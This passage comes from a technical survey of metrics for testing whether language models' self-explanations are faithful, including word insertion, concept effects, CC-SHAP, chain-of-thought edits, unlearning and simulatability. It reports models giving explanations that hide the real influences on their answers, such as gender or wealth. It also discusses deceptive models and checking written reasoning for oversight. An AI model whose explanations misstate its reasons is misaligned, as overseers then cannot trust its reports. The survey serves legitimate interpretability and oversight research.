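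½ + ½ (TPR − FPR)

which gives 0.625 for the terse explainer alone and 0.65 for the wordy one alone. The hull through both has an area of 0.705, since each covers ground that the other doesn't. Random additions move a point along the straight line towards (1, 1). That line already lies inside the hull, so a padded setting placed beside the original one adds no area.

If no point lies above the diagonal, the hull is the triangle below it, so F-AUROC runs from 0.5 to 1. Siegel and colleagues prove that a model whose mentions are independent of impact cannot score above 0.5, given enough data. With limited data it will often score slightly higher, because points that fall above the diagonal by chance add area and points that fall below it don't subtract any, so scores very close to 0.5 are weak evidence of faithfulness.

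F-AUROC also solves the problem in the table above. Each rate is calculated within its own group of insertions, so changing the number of insertions in either group does not change the expected position of any point. The points can still move if the kind of insertion changes. For example, if explanations mention natural-sounding words more often than odd ones, a stricter naturalness filter will move the points, and no formula applied afterwards can correct for this.

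F-AUROC depends on how well a model follows instructions about length. If two models choose words equally well at every level of detail, but only one varies the length of its explanations as asked, that model's points spread further along the curve and enclose more area. This dependence suits Siegel and colleagues, who intend F-AUROC to capture the ability to explain at different levels of detail, but it is a drawback for someone who wants to know only whether the stated reasons are true. A model that pads every explanation, even when told to be concise, also loses area because the unpadded point never appears on the graph.

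The area also averages over levels of detail that perhaps nobody wants. An explainer that mentions 35 of the 100 answer-changing words and 45 of the other 900 has an area of 0.65 on its own, the same as the wordy explainer, though most readers would find the two very different to use. If a model will be asked for explanations in only one way, the TPR and FPR for that way of asking are more informative than the area.

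### How much detail an explanation needs

In *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective*, Zahedzadeh and Bahrak (2026) found a similar trade-off in another kind of explanation, the kind models write while answering multi-step questions. Shortened explanations often remained sufficient to reach the correct answer, but excessive compression reduced accuracy. They tested whether the text justifies the correct answer, which is different from faithfulness. In the sweeping man example, a short explanation could contain everything needed to answer correctly and still omit "greyish".

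*Counterfactual self-explanations* have a similar problem. A model explains its answer by editing the input in a way it predicts will change that answer. The edit is *valid* if the answer does change and *minimal* if it alters no more than necessary. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports that models trade validity against minimality, and that by default they produce trivially valid edits. Describing a patient with every possible symptom will change a diagnosis of good health, but it doesn't show which symptom changed the model's answer. The explanation succeeds by including everything, much as an explanation that copies the input passes the CT.

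### Seventy-five models at five lengths

Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models from 13 families in the version of their paper published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The first version covered 62 models from 8 families. Of the 75, 34 are *pretrained*, meaning they have learned only to continue text, and 41 are *instruction-tuned*, meaning their developers trained them further to do what a user asks. The smallest have half a billion parameters. The paper's text gives 72 billion as the largest size, but its list of models includes the Qwen 1.5 family, which goes up to 110 billion. Seven of the instruction-tuned models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are available only through their developers' interfaces. None of the models is newer than early 2025.

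The datasets were again e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE. Each prompt began with ten worked examples. The researchers drew new examples for every test item but used the same ones before and after the insertion, so that the inserted word was the only difference between the two runs.

They gave the instruction-tuned models five length instructions. Four asked for a very concise, concise, comprehensive or very comprehensive explanation, in the form "Your explanation should be very concise." The fifth did not mention length. They also varied whether the worked examples included human-written explanations, and whether the model explained itself before or after answering. This gave 20 settings for each instruction-tuned model on each dataset. The pretrained models cannot follow a length instruction, so they had only two settings, one for each order of explanation and answer. There were 2,664 combinations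 of model, dataset and setting in total, with about 20,000 insertions in each.

Some of the estimates are rough because insertions rarely change the answer. If 280 insertions out of 20,000 change the answer and the explanations mention half of those words, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points on the TPR and below 1 point on the FPR. Even these margins assume that the insertions are independent, which they aren't, because the researchers made several insertions into the same test item. Siegel and colleagues therefore computed the uncertainty by resampling whole items with all of their insertions. They also warn that they had very few observations for some of the smallest models, which often failed to produce usable output.

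### What the length of the examples does

Models in earlier tests imitated human-written explanations, while instruction-tuned models can explain themselves in their own way. Which kind scored as more faithful on the phi-CCT depended on the dataset.

On e-SNLI and ComVE, the pretrained models had a lower TPR and a lower FPR than the instruction-tuned ones, meaning that they mentioned fewer inserted words of every kind. On ECQA, both rates were higher. A difference in explanation length would explain this pattern, and the measured lengths are consistent with it. The pretrained models wrote explanations of almost the same length as the human-written examples in their prompts. Those examples are shorter than the explanations instruction-tuned models write by default for e-SNLI and ComVE, and longer for ECQA.

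In one ComVE example from the prompts, a blonde woman rides a dragon, and the human explanation is "Dragons do not exist." A model that imitates this explanation has no room to mention an adjective inserted elsewhere in the input sentence. By contrast, an ECQA explanation of why a motorcycle is quicker than a car says that being heavy slows a vehicle down, then also dismisses the options "shiny", "red" and "expensive".

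Instruction-tuned models that received both a request and examples with human-written explanations fell between the two groups. On the ROC graphs for Qwen 2.5, the pretrained models often lay close to the same curve as instruction-tuned models of the same size. So for the most part, the two kinds of model were equally good at picking out the words that mattered, but differed in how many words they picked.

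Siegel and colleagues say only that the results are consistent with length as the underlying factor. This caution seems right, because they did not vary the length of the human-written examples while keeping everything else the same. ECQA explanations refute the wrong options, which may encourage a model to repeat the question in a way that other long explanations wouldn't. Still, the finding weakens any simple comparison of the two kinds of model on the CT or phi-CCT. A researcher could have concluded that pretrained models have a higher CT after testing only ECQA, or a lower one after testing only ComVE, when either result mostly reflected the annotators' style.

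The paper recommends F-AUROC wherever a model can produce explanations at several levels of detail. F-AUROC requires instructions about how long the explanations should be, so it covers only the instruction-tuned models.

### Larger models

Every metric in the study improved with a model's accuracy on the tasks and, within each model family, with its size. The relationship was strongest for F-AUROC. Siegel and colleagues take this as a sign that F-AUROC removes some of the noise that length and rare answer changes add to the other scores.

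The ROC graphs for Qwen 2.5, which comes in seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, are evidence that larger models' higher CT is not only an effect of length, although writing more would raise CT. As size increased, the curve moved up and to the left, so larger models could mention more of the words that mattered and fewer of the words that didn't. Longer explanations alone cannot produce that shift. Larger models may also follow length instructions more closely, which would increase their F-AUROC somewhat, but this would spread points along a curve rather than move it.

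A later study, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), found a similar trend without counting mentions. Models had to edit an input so that their own answer would change. The correlation between model size and the success rate of these edits was 0.87. After controlling for dataset, model family and prompting strategy, each doubling in size was associated with an increase of 12 percentage points in the success rate. The edits stayed close in meaning to the original input in all settings, and the improvement did not come mainly from longer or broader explanations. The closeness of the edits is in slight tension with the trivially valid edits reported in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, though staying close in meaning is a looser requirement than making the smallest edit that works.

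Mayne and colleagues, who score explanations by how well they help predict the model's other answers, found mixed trends with model size. Weak models were less faithful, but the relationship no longer held past a modest level of capability. The gains measured by inserting words may therefore come mostly from weaker models. The two methods may also measure different things, since noticing one odd adjective is a narrower skill than conveying how one would decide a range of similar cases.

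### Faithful, or only plausible

Siegel and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt that faithfulness will keep improving without special effort as models grow. Pretrained models that imitated human explanations did about as well as models of the same size that explained themselves in their own way. The people who wrote the human explanations knew nothing about how any language model decides, so imitating them may work simply because people and models treat similar features of these problems as important.

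One hypothesis is that explanations become more faithful with model size because larger models decide in more human ways, not because they get better at reporting how they decide. Suppose a task has one natural solution and a model is good enough to find it. A person asked to justify the answer would describe that solution, and so would a model trained to sound like a person. The model's explanation would be accurate, but only because the most plausible account happened to match what it did. It would not need any access to its own decision process.

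The museum and greyish building examples show how this could raise a score. A model that wrote only plausible explanations would probably mention "exultantly", because it clearly bears on the hypothesis, and leave out "greyish". If "greyish" no longer affected a larger model's prediction, leaving it out would no longer count as a miss. The TPR would rise without any change in how the model writes explanations. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* finds that larger models' explanations also overlap more with human rationales. This fits the account above, but it would fit equally well if the models really do report their reasons.

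The difference between a plausible explanation and a true one matters most when people would object to a model's real reasons. One proposal for overseeing AI systems is to have them reason in writing and then check what they write, in order to catch cases such as deception, where the plausible explanation is not the true one. A high F-AUROC on questions about field trips and fish markets is weak evidence of how faithful a model's explanations are in those cases.

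Siegel and colleagues suggest two kinds of experiment that would be more informative. One would use ambiguous tasks with several reasonable routes to an answer, and insertions that affect only some of those routes, to test whether the model reports the route it took. The other would give the model a reason to conceal its reasoning, for instance by telling it to ignore a feature it needs to reach the highest accuracy. In both, a model that only wrote what a person would find convincing should often give the wrong reason.

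## Comparing an explanation with the measured causes of the answer

People may object to a model's real reasons for a hiring decision. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times which of two candidates was more qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Most of the explanations cited the candidates' skills, traits and ages, but none cited gender.

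Word insertion would miss this, because gender was already in the question. Finding it requires measuring how much each part of the question affects the answer, then comparing those effects with the parts cited in the explanation.

### The effects of whole concepts

Matton and colleagues work with *concepts*, pieces of information in a question that could have been different, such as the candidates' ages. An auxiliary language model (GPT-4o) lists the concepts in each question and rewrites the question with one of them changed or removed. The tested model then answers every version 50 times. The effect of a concept C on the answer Y to question x is

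CE(x, C) = average over the other values c′ of D(P(Y | x with C = c′) ‖ P(Y | x))

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is 0 if they are identical and has no upper limit. The auxiliary model also reads each explanation and decides whether it treats C as a reason:

EE(x, C) = average over all values c of P(explanation credits C | x with C = c)

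This average includes the original question. The faithfulness score is the Pearson correlation between CE and EE across the question's concepts, so it is high if the explanations credit the influential concepts more often than the others.

One question describes two volunteers at a bake sale, one rich and one on a low income. The poorer man asks for help with measuring, and the rich man checks the oven a second time. The model must say which man is "generally incompetent". The options include "Undetermined", which all three tested models nearly always chose.

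| Concept | GPT-3.5: CE | GPT-3.5: EE | GPT-4o: CE | GPT-4o: EE | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: CE | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: EE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the men were doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| Activity they signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Faithfulness score | 0.72 | | −0.34 | | 0.45 | |

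The GPT models' explanations gave the question's ambiguity as the reason for their answers. But both models often chose the man asking for help when the men's wealth was removed, although the question was no less ambiguous. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the models decline to judge people once a social identity appears, and that the explanations hide this. They also found social bias in GPT-3.5, which became more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help when they swapped the men's wealth, making him the rich one.

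The table also shows how little information one question provides. A correlation across three concepts is unstable, so Matton and colleagues use a statistical model that draws each question's score towards what is typical of the dataset. GPT-4o's score is −0.34, whereas the ordinary correlation would be −0.50. Claude's three effects are equal to two decimal places, which leaves almost nothing to correlate, so its score of 0.45 probably depends more on the other questions than on this one. The 90% credible interval for that score runs from −0.18 to 1.00.

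A model can also score well despite a serious omission, so the list of concepts behind the score is more useful than the score itself. GPT-3.5 gets 0.72 on this question, yet its explanations almost never cite wealth as a reason, although wealth had a large effect. Across 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, with credible intervals that overlap heavily. Matton and colleagues note that GPT-3.5's omissions may still be the most harmful, because they more often hid social bias, while GPT-4o's more often hid the effect of safety training.

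On 30 medical exam questions the scores were lower, at 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude. In one question, a 19-year-old woman collapses at cheerleading practice and later refuses fluids and meals, and the model must choose her long-term treatment. Her mental status on arrival had the largest effect of any concept on Claude's answer (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

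Errors by the auxiliary model can distort both halves of the comparison. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) reused the metric on the same kind of social bias question in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*. They found that their auxiliary model often mixed up which answer option referred to which person, so they had to relabel the people "Person 1" and "Person 2". *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) instead uses pairs of profiles with four attributes each, so the experimenters know in advance what they can vary.

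Matton and colleagues acknowledge another error, which occurs when concepts carry the same information. If a candidate is 54 and has thirty years of experience, removing her age changes little, because the model can still infer that she isn't young. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) therefore measures each feature in two ways. It changes the feature to test whether the answer needs it, and it keeps the feature while removing the other changeable information to test whether the feature is enough to preserve the answer. The models had to cite their top three factors from a fixed list, which avoids having to interpret prose but means the study doesn't test free-text explanations. The models' rankings agreed only partly with the measured effects, and the cited factors were not reliably the three strongest by either measure.

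### Comparing the input's contributions

Parcalabescu and Frank's metric, *CC-SHAP*, needs no rewritten questions. It calculates how much each *token* of the input (a word or part of a word) contributes to the answer, does the same for the explanation, and compares the two. The contribution of token j is its *Shapley value*, an idea from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players:

φ_j = Σ over S of [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] × (val(S ∪ {j}) − val(S))

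Here N is the number of input tokens, S runs over every set of tokens that excludes j, and val(S) is the probability the model assigns to its output when given only the tokens in S. The Shapley value is the average change in this probability from revealing token j. The number of sets doubles with each extra token, so Parcalabescu and Frank estimate the average from a random sample of sets.

They divide each contribution by the sum of the absolute values of all the contributions, which puts the answer and the explanation on the same scale. An explanation has many tokens of its own, so they calculate the input's contributions to each one and average them. If a_j and e_j are the resulting contributions to the answer and the explanation, then

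CC-SHAP = Σ a_j e_j / (√(Σ a_j²) × √(Σ e_j²))

The score is the cosine similarity between two lists, the inputs' contributions to the answer and their contributions to the explanation. It ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose a patient's age, chest pain and cholesterol contribute 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to a diagnosis, but 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 to its explanation. The score is 0.18 / 0.54, or about 0.33. If the two lists matched, it would be 1.

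CC-SHAP does not take into account what the explanation says. If a model wrote "his age made no difference", the patient's age would probably contribute a lot to that sentence, and if it also contributed a lot to the diagnosis, the false denial would raise the score. In *What LLMs Explain Is Not What They Believe*, Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) object more generally that such tests do not assess the explanation's text directly. The choice of formula also matters. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), a larger study of the same kind of consistency, reports that a rank correlation gives a sharper and more stable signal than the cosine.

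Parcalabescu and Frank also ran CC-SHAP and the main existing tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. This was the first such comparison, and results varied widely between tests. On e-SNLI, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations counted as faithful ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. CC-SHAP agreed most often with the word-insertion test. Chat models generally scored as more consistent than their base models, and scores showed no clear trend with model size.

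Some of this disagreement is unsurprising, because several tests examine post-hoc explanations and others chains of thought, and because with 100 examples a percentage near 50 has a margin of error of about 10 points. Many of the models also could not do the tasks. Llama 2 7B got 23% of the e-SNLI answers right, where guessing would get 33%. On ComVE, GPT-2 had the highest CC-SHAP score for chains of thought, 0.35, but chose correctly between two options only 49% of the time. Evidently, a model's answer and explanation can depend on the same input words even when the model does no better than guessing.

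### Is self-consistency all that these tests measure?

Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that such tests check only consistency applies to CC-SHAP too. They consider consistent outputs necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model might use different parameters to produce its answer and its explanation, and training could still make the two consistent. A deceptive model could also give consistent outputs. Conversely, a model could use the same parameters for both and contradict itself. They argue that judging faithfulness requires looking inside the model, and add that even then it is unclear how much the processes behind the answer and the explanation can differ before the explanation stops being faithful.

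These tests compare a model's claim about its behavior with the behavior itself, not just with another claim. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) describes a test in which a model tries to reverse its own hiring recommendation by editing the resume, then judges the edited resume in a separate session. If the recommendation does not change, the model was wrong about what would change it, regardless of its internal computation. *Self-CTRL* (2026) similarly treats faithful self-explanation as agreement between how a model says it handles a class of requests and how it handles a particular request in that class.

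The reply works for claims about which factors matter, but not for claims about process. The claim that gender played no part in choosing a nurse implies that swapping the genders would not change the choice, and swapping them does change it. But if a model writes that it first ruled out two options and then weighed the other two, an experimenter could change the question in many ways without learning whether it did so. The self-consistency argument therefore limits what we can conclude when an explanation passes a test, but a failure is still good evidence that the explanation left out or misstated an influence.

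Even a failed test needs a control, however, because a change in the answer after an edit may have nothing to do with the edited concept. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that language models can give different answers to identical inputs, and that removing a comma can change an answer. Matton and colleagues deal with the randomness by using 50 answers per question, but this does not control for sensitivity to wording. Rephrasing the question without changing any concept would show how much the answers change because of wording alone.

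### Editing the chain of thought

When the reasoning comes before the answer, experimenters can edit the reasoning instead of the question. Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, do this in four ways:

- They cut the reasoning short and ask for the answer immediately. If the answer is the same as with the full text, the model did not need the rest.
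- Another language model inserts a mistake, and the tested model continues from there. If the answer doesn't change, the model may be ignoring its own reasoning.
- Another language model rewords the beginning, and the tested model writes the rest. Here the answer should stay the same, because a change would suggest that the particular wording carried information that a reader cannot see.
- They replace the whole text with a row of dots.

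The dots are a control for length. A model performs more computation when it has more text to process before answering, so a chain of thought might help even if its content is irrelevant. To test this, Lanham and colleagues varied the number of dots with the lengths of real chains of thought on each task. The dots did not improve accuracy, so extra computation alone did not explain why the reasoning helped.

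*LIFT* (2025) writes the truncation test as a formula for a question q, an answer a and reasoning steps r₁ to r_n:

s_i = log p(a | q, r₁, …, r_n) − log p(a | q, r₁, …, r_(i−1))

If the answer has a probability of 0.9 after the full reasoning but 0.3 after the first two steps, then s₃ is log(0.9 / 0.3), or about 1.1. A score near zero means that the answer was already about as likely after the earlier steps as after the full reasoning. Truncation also avoids the unnatural or inconsistent text that inserted mistakes can produce, which itself affects the answer.

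The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. This dependence was strongest on AQuA (algebra word problems) and LogiQA (logic questions), perhaps because the models could not do these well without writing out their reasoning. It was not strongly related to how much the reasoning improved accuracy. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), corrupting the reasoning changed the models' answers much more often when they had broken the question into subquestions than when they had written an ordinary chain of thought.

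A model can also ignore an edit for good reasons. In one of Parcalabescu and Frank's examples, a model works out 3! as 1 × 2 × 3, and the experimenter changes the product from 6 to 8. The model still answers 6. The test counts this as unfaithful, but a careful person who noticed the error would also answer 6. Parcalabescu and Frank object that the test assumes the model needs its chain of thought. If the model can answer from the question alone, the test cannot distinguish relying on the question from misreporting how it got the answer.

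Their results for GPT-2 show how much depends on whether a model reacts to edits at all. These are the percentages of e-SNLI chains of thought that each test counted as faithful:

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B chat | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 53 | 27 | 0 |
| Inserted mistake | 58 | 18 | 0 |
| Dots | 57 | 27 | 0 |
| Paraphrase | 47 | 71 | 100 |

GPT-2 does not react to the edits, so it fails the three tests in which the answer should change and passes the paraphrase test, in which the answer should stay the same. The chat model also scores higher than the base model only on paraphrase. Averaging the four tests would largely cancel out such differences, so it is better to report each score separately and to read the paraphrase result alongside the others.

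### The link with accuracy

Lanham and colleagues also compared models from one proprietary family, ranging from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, and found that the answers of the 13-billion-parameter model depended most on the reasoning. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, point out that small models often favor a particular answer option. Suppose a model picks (A) 90% of the time and (B) otherwise, regardless of the question. Its answers with and without reasoning will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²) because it favors (A), but the high match rate looks like evidence that the reasoning has no influence.

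After Bentham and colleagues corrected for this bias, the small models appeared much less unfaithful. The corrected score was also closely related to accuracy on the task (R² = 0.74), so the researchers doubted that it measures faithfulness. Arithmetic helps to explain the link. If a model is right 95% of the time both with and without reasoning, its two answers must agree on at least 90% of questions, so it will look unfaithful mainly because it is good at the task.

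The score is still meaningful, since a measure of dependence should fall as the task gets easier for the model. But it measures only causal faithfulness, so a low score does not show that the text misdescribes the model's reasons. Later studies try to control for accuracy. For example, *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts single steps and uses only examples the model answered correctly.

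Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared automatic metrics with human judgements of whether chains of thought were faithful. Calling every chain with a wrong answer unfaithful matched or beat every purpose-built metric, with an AUROC of 0.696, where 0.5 is chance. The metrics scored between 0.63 and 0.67 among correct answers, but none did detectably better than chance among wrong answers, which accounted for 69% of the unfaithful cases. The human labels may partly explain these results, since annotators might be quicker to call reasoning unfaithful when it leads to a wrong answer. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human ratings also applies here.

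### Erasing a reasoning step from the model

A model that does not need to read its chain of thought may still be using the same information from its parameters. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, test for this with a method called *FUR*. They train the model further so that it loses the information in one reasoning step, then ask the question again without any chain of thought. If the answer changes, the model was probably relying on that information.

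In the notation of *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), slightly simplified, M(x) is the original model's answer without reasoning and M_i(x) is its answer after unlearning step i:

FUR = 1 if M_i(x) ≠ M(x) for at least one step i, and 0 otherwise

FUR applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without its chain of thought. In these cases, the truncation test would count the explanation as unfaithful because removing it doesn't change the answer, but FUR can still find support for it.

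Tutek and colleagues tested four models on four multiple-choice datasets and could often change the answer by erasing a key reasoning step. The models' new chains of thought then supported different answers, which suggests that the erasure affected more than the choice of a letter. The steps that mattered most to the answer were often not the ones people found plausible as reasons.

A chain of thought passes if just one step is influential, so a longer chain has more chances to pass, much as extra word insertions give an explanation more chances to fail. A chain with one influential step and nine irrelevant ones scores the same as one with ten influential steps. Unlearning can also damage related knowledge. Tutek and colleagues penalize changes in the model's other outputs to limit this. Even with that penalty, a changed answer cannot prove that the model had used the erased information in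 the way the text described.

### Does the explanation contain enough information?

The last design tests whether the model gives the same answer on other inputs that the explanation fits. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) uses the example of a model that labels a picture "savannah" because it contains a zebra. If that explanation is *sufficient*, the model should give the same label to every picture with a zebra. This is easy to check for zebras, but it is hard to say which other inputs fit an explanation written as a paragraph of prose.

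Nguyen and colleagues have the model under test generate those inputs. Their metric, *SCSuff* (self-consistent sufficiency), works as follows:

1. The model answers the original input.
2. The model explains its answer.
3. Given the explanation, the model writes alternative inputs that could have the same explanation.
4. The model answers each alternative, and the experimenters compare these answers with the original one.

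In symbols, an explanation e of input x is sufficient if

p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | x′) p(x′ | e) dx′

The right-hand side is the average of the model's answers y over the alternative inputs x′. SCSuff is an information-theoretic measure of how far the explanation is from meeting this condition.

Whether an explanation is sufficient depends on which alternative inputs are considered. Suppose a model explains that a man does not have heart disease because his cholesterol and blood pressure are normal. The model may give the same answer for every alternative if all are men in their forties, which makes the explanation sufficient, but some answers will change if the alternatives include men in their sixties, which makes it insufficient. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, unless the output is constant given the explanation, an explanation can be sufficient under one distribution of inputs and insufficient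 under another. They use the model's own alternatives because these represent the inputs that the explanation covers for that model.

This should favor the model, since it interprets its own words, but Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations were generally insufficient and that scores were only weakly related to model size or accuracy. SCSuff agreed with tests that target particular features, where those tests can be used, but does not require choosing the features beforehand. The highest and lowest scores could also be predicted from the model's internal state at the last token.

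A sufficient explanation can still be unfaithful. An explanation that copies the whole input, which defeats the CT, would also be perfectly sufficient, because no other input would fit it. A false explanation can also score high. For example, a model might answer "contradiction" because the input contains the word "yard", but explain that a race track is not usually in someone's yard. Nearly all the alternative inputs would also contain "yard", so the model would keep giving the same answer and the false explanation would score high.

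### Which explanations and models each design can handle

| Design | Can it test post-hoc explanations? | What it needs from the tested model |
|---|---|---|
| Concept effects | Yes | Repeated answers and explanations |
| CC-SHAP | Yes | Token probabilities |
| Edits to the chain of thought | No | A way to replace its reasoning text |
| FUR | Perhaps | Weights that the experimenter can change |
| SCSuff | Yes | Answers to its own alternative inputs |

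Editing the chain of thought cannot test a post-hoc explanation, because the explanation comes after the answer. It is less clear whether FUR can. Tutek and colleagues designed it for chains of thought, but it checks the answer the model gives without any reasoning text, so in principle an experimenter could erase the statements in a post-hoc explanation instead.

Concept effects are the easiest to measure on commercial models because they require only ordinary questions and answers, though many of them. CC-SHAP can work without the model's weights, but it needs probabilities that companies often withhold, and it took Parcalabescu and Frank about four minutes per example. Of these designs, only FUR requires the weights. Metrics that trace how information flows through a model's layers also require them, so they can't be used on models available only through a company's interface.

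## Testing whether an explanation helps predict the model's behaviour

Someone who knows why a model gave one answer should be better at predicting its other answers. *Simulatability* is how well an observer, either a person or a second language model, can predict a model's answers given its explanations. The experimenter does not have to decide beforehand which words or concepts an explanation should mention, because anything that helps the observer predict correctly raises the explanation's score.

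### Explanations that give away the answer

In the simplest version of the test, an observer sees an input and the model's explanation, then predicts the model's answer. Most explanations reveal that answer, a problem researchers call *label leakage*. If a model writes "his normal cholesterol makes heart disease unlikely", an observer will predict that the model answered "no heart disease", even if cholesterol had nothing to do with its answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that human-written explanations leak the answer about 85% of the time in CoS-E and 97% in e-SNLI.

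An observer can also succeed without the explanation, if the answer is easy to guess from the input. The *leakage-adjusted simulatability* (LAS) score corrects for both problems. Hase and colleagues trained a T5 model as the observer and had it predict each answer from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. An explanation counts as leaking if the observer gets the answer right from the explanation alone. If A(x) is the observer's accuracy with only the input and A(x, e) its accuracy with both, then

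LAS₀ = A(x, e) − A(x), among explanations that do not leak

LAS₁ = A(x, e) − A(x), among explanations that leak

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Suppose 900 of 1,000 explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy from 80% to 98%, while the other 100 lower it from 70% to 66%. The overall gain is 15.8 points, but LAS is (18 − 4) / 2 = 7 points because it weights the two groups equally.

The adjustment changed the results considerably. One model wrote its explanations without access to its own answer. On e-SNLI, the observer predicted that model's answers with 93.7% accuracy, but the LAS was −15.8, mostly because the explanations that did not leak the answer misled the observer. Human explanations scored 4.3 on e-SNLI and 14.7 on CoS-E, while the best model scored 6.7 and 10.3. Crowdworkers' ratings of the explanations did not correlate well with LAS, and the best predictor of a high rating was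 whether the explanation gave away the answer.

LAS has its own weaknesses. If 97% of explanations leak, the remaining 3% determine half the score, so the estimate is noisy. The non-leaking explanations are also, by definition, those from which the observer guesses wrongly, so a disproportionate number of them will be misleading. And as Hase and colleagues point out, a leak is not a fault in itself, since a good reason for an answer usually reveals the answer.

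### Moving the test to new inputs

A simpler test is to have the observer predict the model's answer to a different input. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this *counterfactual simulatability*. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, an observer should expect it to say that penguins can fly too. In a real case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. But it said no when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there. The explanation was sensible, but a reader relying on it would have expected GPT-4 to say yes.

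Chen and colleagues had language models write new questions to which an explanation seemed relevant. Annotators then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one, and the experimenters dropped those where it did not. The remaining questions give two scores:

- *Precision* is the share of these questions on which the model gives the answer that the annotators inferred.
- *Generality* is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of these questions.

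The explanations "Muslims do not eat pork" and "people do not eat meat" could be equally precise, but the second would be more general because it applies to a wider range of questions.

Precision was 77 to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require combining several facts. GPT-4's explanations were more precise than GPT-3.5's, and chains of thought were about as precise as post-hoc explanations. Precision had almost no correlation (0.01) with how plausible people found the explanations, so Chen and colleagues warn that training models to please human raters may not make their explanations more informative.

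As a sanity check, they also made the model justify the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. This is reassuring, but the test is easy, since an argument for "no" will obviously mislead someone trying to predict a model that says "yes". It is much harder to tell which of two explanations for the same answer is more faithful.

The annotators had to fill gaps in the explanations with their own common sense. If a model's explanation states that omnivores can use chopsticks, annotators will expect the model to answer "yes" when asked whether pigs can. A model that doesn't classify pigs as omnivores will answer "no", which is consistent with its explanation but lowers its precision. Precision also isn't compared with how well people predict the model's answers without the explanation. A score of 80% on yes/no questions would show that the explanation helps if people scored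 50% without it, but not if they already scored 80%.

*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) extends both scores to tasks with open-ended output. In these tasks, the observer infers a set of possible outputs, and the explanation is precise if the model's actual output is in that set.

### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne and colleagues supply the missing baseline. A predictor model sees a question, the tested model's answer to it, and a new question. It predicts the tested model's answer to the new question once without the explanation and once with it. The *Normalized Simulatability Gain* (NSG) is

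NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.78, the NSG is 0.08 / 0.30, so explanations remove about 27% of the predictor's errors. An NSG of 1 means that predictions become perfect, 0 means that the explanations don't help, and a negative value means that they make predictions worse. The predictor is given the original answer in both conditions, so repeating it in the explanation doesn't raise the NSG.

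The new questions come from tables of records. Six of the seven datasets involve a yes/no prediction about heart disease, diabetes, the recurrence of breast cancer, income, employees leaving their jobs, or customers' responses to a bank's marketing. Mayne and colleagues sorted numerical features such as age into bands. For each starting record, they then collected records that differed from it in at most two features, alternating between those with the same correct label and those with a different one. The seventh dataset, Moral Machines, consists of dilemmas in which a self-driving car must kill one of two groups. Its pairs have the same kinds of characters in different numbers.

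This avoids some of the odd cases that come from editing one feature at a time, such as a patient in her thirties who reached menopause after 40. But the employee records are synthetic, and a program generated the moral dilemmas. The balancing also applies to the correct labels, not to the tested model's answers, so a model that nearly always gives the same answer will rarely change it between the two questions.

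### Results for 18 models

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, all released in 2025, on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each dataset. They averaged the results over five predictors: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. NSG was positive for every model, from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. The table shows ten of the models. Its last column gives the share of explanations that were *highly misleading*, the paper's term for those with which all five predictors were wrong.

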